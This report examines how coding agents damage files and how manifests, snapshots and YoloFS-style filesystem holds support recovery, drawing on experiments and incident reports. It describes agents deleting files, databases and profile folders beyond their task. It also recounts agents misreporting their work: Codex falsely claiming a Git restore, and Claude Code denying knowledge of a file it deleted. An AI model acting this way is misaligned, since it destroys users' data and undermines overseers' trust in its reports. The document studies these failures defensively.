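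The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 11 tasks with hidden damage mentioned in the first section. Some commands ran a short script that the agent could read. Others passed through several files or used a compiled program with no source code available. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program into readable code and asked the user before continuing. Codex asked for permission in all 11 tasks, but it described the command and not the damage, so the researchers expected that a user would probably agree.

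Claude Code used YoloFS to reverse damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In one, it saw that a code-checking program had deleted two files, judged this unusual and restored them. In one of the three tasks where it accepted the damage, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the project's source folder but treated this as a normal part of deployment.

| Function | What the 11 tasks tested | Result | What they left untested |
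|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Whether an agent recognises damage in a list of changed files | Yes in 8 | Whether a person would |
| Holding back | Whether damage reaches the real files before approval | No in all 11 | Whether a person would refuse approval |
| Undoing | Whether an agent can reverse changes still awaiting approval | Yes in 8 | Changes already accepted, or made outside the filesystem |

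Holding back has the strongest support because it protected the real files even when the agent misjudged the damage. The results also support combining showing and undoing, but how much either achieves alone is unclear because Claude Code always had both the list and the means to reverse the changes. With 11 tasks and one model, the eight successes give only a rough estimate of how often an agent would catch such damage.

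The protection added little overhead. On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, though these counts exclude the time a user would spend on the final review. Reading and writing a large file took about as long as on an ordinary Linux filesystem. In a longer test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the main delay was an extra 3.5 seconds to write more than 100,000 accepted files to the disk.

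### Is an entry useful if the deletion takes nine seconds?

A manifest entry may appear while a deletion is still running, but a person will rarely read it in time to stop the deletion. In the invented example below, an agent starts deleting 9,000 files at 14:00 on 2 March 2026, at a steady 1,000 files per second. The system took its last snapshot at 13:30 and keeps it for seven days.

| Time | Event | Files still in place | What someone can still save |
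|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 13:59:59 | The agent is about to run the command | 9,000 | Everything, if the system holds the command back |
| 2 March, 14:00:01 | The first manifest entry appears | 8,000 | Those 8,000, if a program stops the command at once |
| 2 March, 14:00:09 | The deletion ends | 0 | All files that existed at 13:30, as they were then |
| 2 March, 14:05:00 | A person reads the entry | 0 | The same |
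| 9 March, 13:30:00 | The snapshot expires | 0 | Nothing from this snapshot |

The entry at second one can prevent further loss only if software acts on it, for instance by enforcing a limit on deletions. If that software took two seconds to respond, it would save 6,000 files instead of 8,000. Some deletions can't be stopped partway through. At PocketOS, the agent sent a single request that nobody could cancel.

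The person who arrives at 14:05 is too late to stop anything but still has six days, 23 hours and 25 minutes to restore the snapshot. They can learn from the entry which files are missing, that a copy exists and when it will expire. This matters most if the agent has reported that the files are gone for good, because the reader might otherwise not try to restore them in time. Someone who first reads the entry on 10 March can find out which files were lost, but the snapshot will have expired.

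The snapshot doesn't include work done between 13:30 and 14:00. Restoring it over the live folder could also erase newer work, so it is safer to restore it somewhere else. Railway's *point in time recovery*, a guide for its database customers, describes a system that builds a second database from an archive kept for seven days and leaves the original untouched. If the archive lacks a file the restoration needs, the new database stays offline instead of starting with records silently missing.

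### Changes outside the watched area

In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project folder, so a manifest limited to that folder would have missed some or all of it. In one of these reports, Claude Code was removing folders when it followed Windows junctions out of them and deleted the user's profile folders. In a similar incident later, an agent deleted 48,000 files from a live project.

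A manifest that tracked only an agent's built-in tools would miss more. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot tracked edits made with those tools but missed changes made by shell commands, which caused 65% of the damage in their reports. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's checkpoints also omit most edits by subagents, and restoring a checkpoint skips files that are links to other files. If Claude Code has captured no edits since a chosen point, its menu does not offer to restore the code, and a user could easily take that to mean nothing had changed.

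The remedy is to record effects at the level where they occur. YoloFS covers the computer's whole filesystem, so it can record a change whichever tool or command made it. But it runs only on Linux and covers only files. As built, it could not have recorded the deletion of Replit's database, the loss of the PocketOS volume or Gupta's misplaced files on Windows. The researchers suggest that the same approach may work for databases and online services, but did not test it. The company that runs a remote system would have to supply the manifest entries for it.

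Until then, a manifest should list what it did not cover. In the invented invoice example from the first section, a line reading "Remote databases: not recorded" would keep a reader from assuming that no remote database had changed.

A manifest kept in the right place can still miss a change if the program crashes after making the change but before recording the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends that the system record what it intends to do before it acts and, after a crash, compare its records with the actual state of whatever it was changing. Until it has made that comparison, the accurate entry for a deletion is "requested, result unknown".

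Leaked secrets, which account for 17% of the reports, need a different safeguard because an agent can leak a password without changing any files. A manifest could list the files the agent had read, but by then the secret would be out, and a leak can't be undone. YoloFS therefore checks permission before the agent reads a file.

### Backups that only the provider can see

A local record cannot show what copies a hosting company holds. At PocketOS this led to a false report of loss, but it could also lead to a false report that data is recoverable. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after a database command erased a business's bookings, customer details and financial records. The post cited Abdelwahab's account of the offsite backups that had saved PocketOS's data.

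The accepted answer was that those safeguards did not apply. The PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume, which Railway treats as an event in its own infrastructure. In this case, a valid command had erased data inside an intact volume. It is unclear from the answer why an offsite copy of the volume, if one existed, could not have helped. Still, a manifest that listed "disaster backup" as the restore point would have wrongly suggested that the data could be recovered.

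The restore column therefore has to reflect how the data was lost as well as where it was stored. Only the provider can fill it in reliably. If the provider hasn't, the entry should be "unknown, ask the provider", because someone might give up after reading "none" or wait after reading "backup exists".

*POLAR* (2026), a proposal for preventing harmful actions by agents, would show the recovery steps for an action to the person approving it. If there were none, that person would find out before the action ran. The steps would still be only as reliable as the system's information about its backups.

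### Why recovery needs its own design

In *Remediation*, an essay published soon after the July 2025 incidents, Vanlightly argues that designers must plan for recovery separately from error prevention. The Replit and Gemini CLI agents each did damage and then failed to repair it. In Vanlightly's account, an agent's picture of the system can drift from its real state. The agent then plans the repair from the same faulty picture and may do further harm.

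Vanlightly therefore looks for ways to recover that do not depend on the agent. Databases offer several examples, such as a journal that records each operation before it happens, old versions that nobody can overwrite, and read-only backups. Before deployment, the designer should ask whether each potentially harmful action can be undone, and who or what would undo it.

The essay accepts the probably wrong explanation that Gemini CLI's commands destroyed Gupta's files one by one. Its argument doesn't depend on that explanation, since the agent was mistaken about where the files were either way. If the agent had rewritten the files from its context, Gupta might have kept the imperfect copies while the originals were still in C:\.

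The YoloFS experiments support the argument, but they also suggest that an agent can help with recovery if outside software supplies an accurate list of changes and a saved state. With both, Claude Code repaired its own damage in eight of 11 tasks.

Recovery also has to account for actions that have already taken effect outside the system. Suppose an agent emails an invoice and then returns to a checkpoint from before the email. It has no memory of sending the invoice, so it sends another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long tasks, cites several recent works that found such repetition in systems that do not record which outside actions have taken place. The experimental system Planarian stores a compensating action for each remote change, as a cancellation might compensate for a booking. This works only if such an action exists and succeeds. *Always-On Agents*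 found 27 rollback mechanisms in its survey and even fewer ways to reverse outside effects, so most of the 27 must deal with the agent's own memory or workflow.

### Lists too long to read

A complete manifest may be too long for anyone to check. The kernel test that took YoloFS an extra 3.5 seconds produced more than 100,000 files. At one line per second, a person would need almost 28 hours to read its manifest. Zhong and colleagues found that users who face frequent prompts tend to approve everything, and a long manifest could easily have the same effect.

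Grouping the manifest's entries helps, but each group must keep the details that would reveal damage. In the iCloud case, "110 documents copied" would suggest success unless the entry also gave their total size, 0 bytes. Hiding routine items is risky for the same reason, since a build command can delete source files along with temporary ones. The manifest should list deletions, overwritten files and anything outside the project first, however few there are.

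An agent can make a first pass through the list, as Claude Code did in the experiments. The damage it missed, such as new settings after an installation, looked like part of the job. A hurried person might accept those changes too. The experiments can't show how well either would check a long list, because the test projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code.

### What if the agent writes the manifest?

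A manifest written by an agent contains the agent's mistakes, and the restore column is especially prone to them. In one of the 290 reports, Codex deleted files and then falsely described restoring them from Git, which had never held a copy. In another, Claude Code deleted the specification it was working from and then denied any knowledge of it, so its manifest would presumably have omitted that file. The researchers say the 11% of agents that made false statements were lying, but these examples do not show intent.

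A recorded manifest avoids this dependence on the agent. Jarmak applies the same principle to finished work. An agent's report that it is done should only trigger a check, and the system should mark the work complete only on independent evidence.

Even software can record the wrong thing if it logs what a tool was supposed to do instead of what it did. One report describes a fault in Cline's editing tool, which emptied a file when it could not find the text to replace and then displayed a message saying it had reversed the change. A manifest based on that message would have been false, although no language model wrote it. Comparing the file's contents before and after the edit would have exposed the error.

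The agent must also be unable to delete the manifest. In another report, a Cursor agent erased a project's files and then crashed. The user lost the chat history and the checkpoints needed for recovery.
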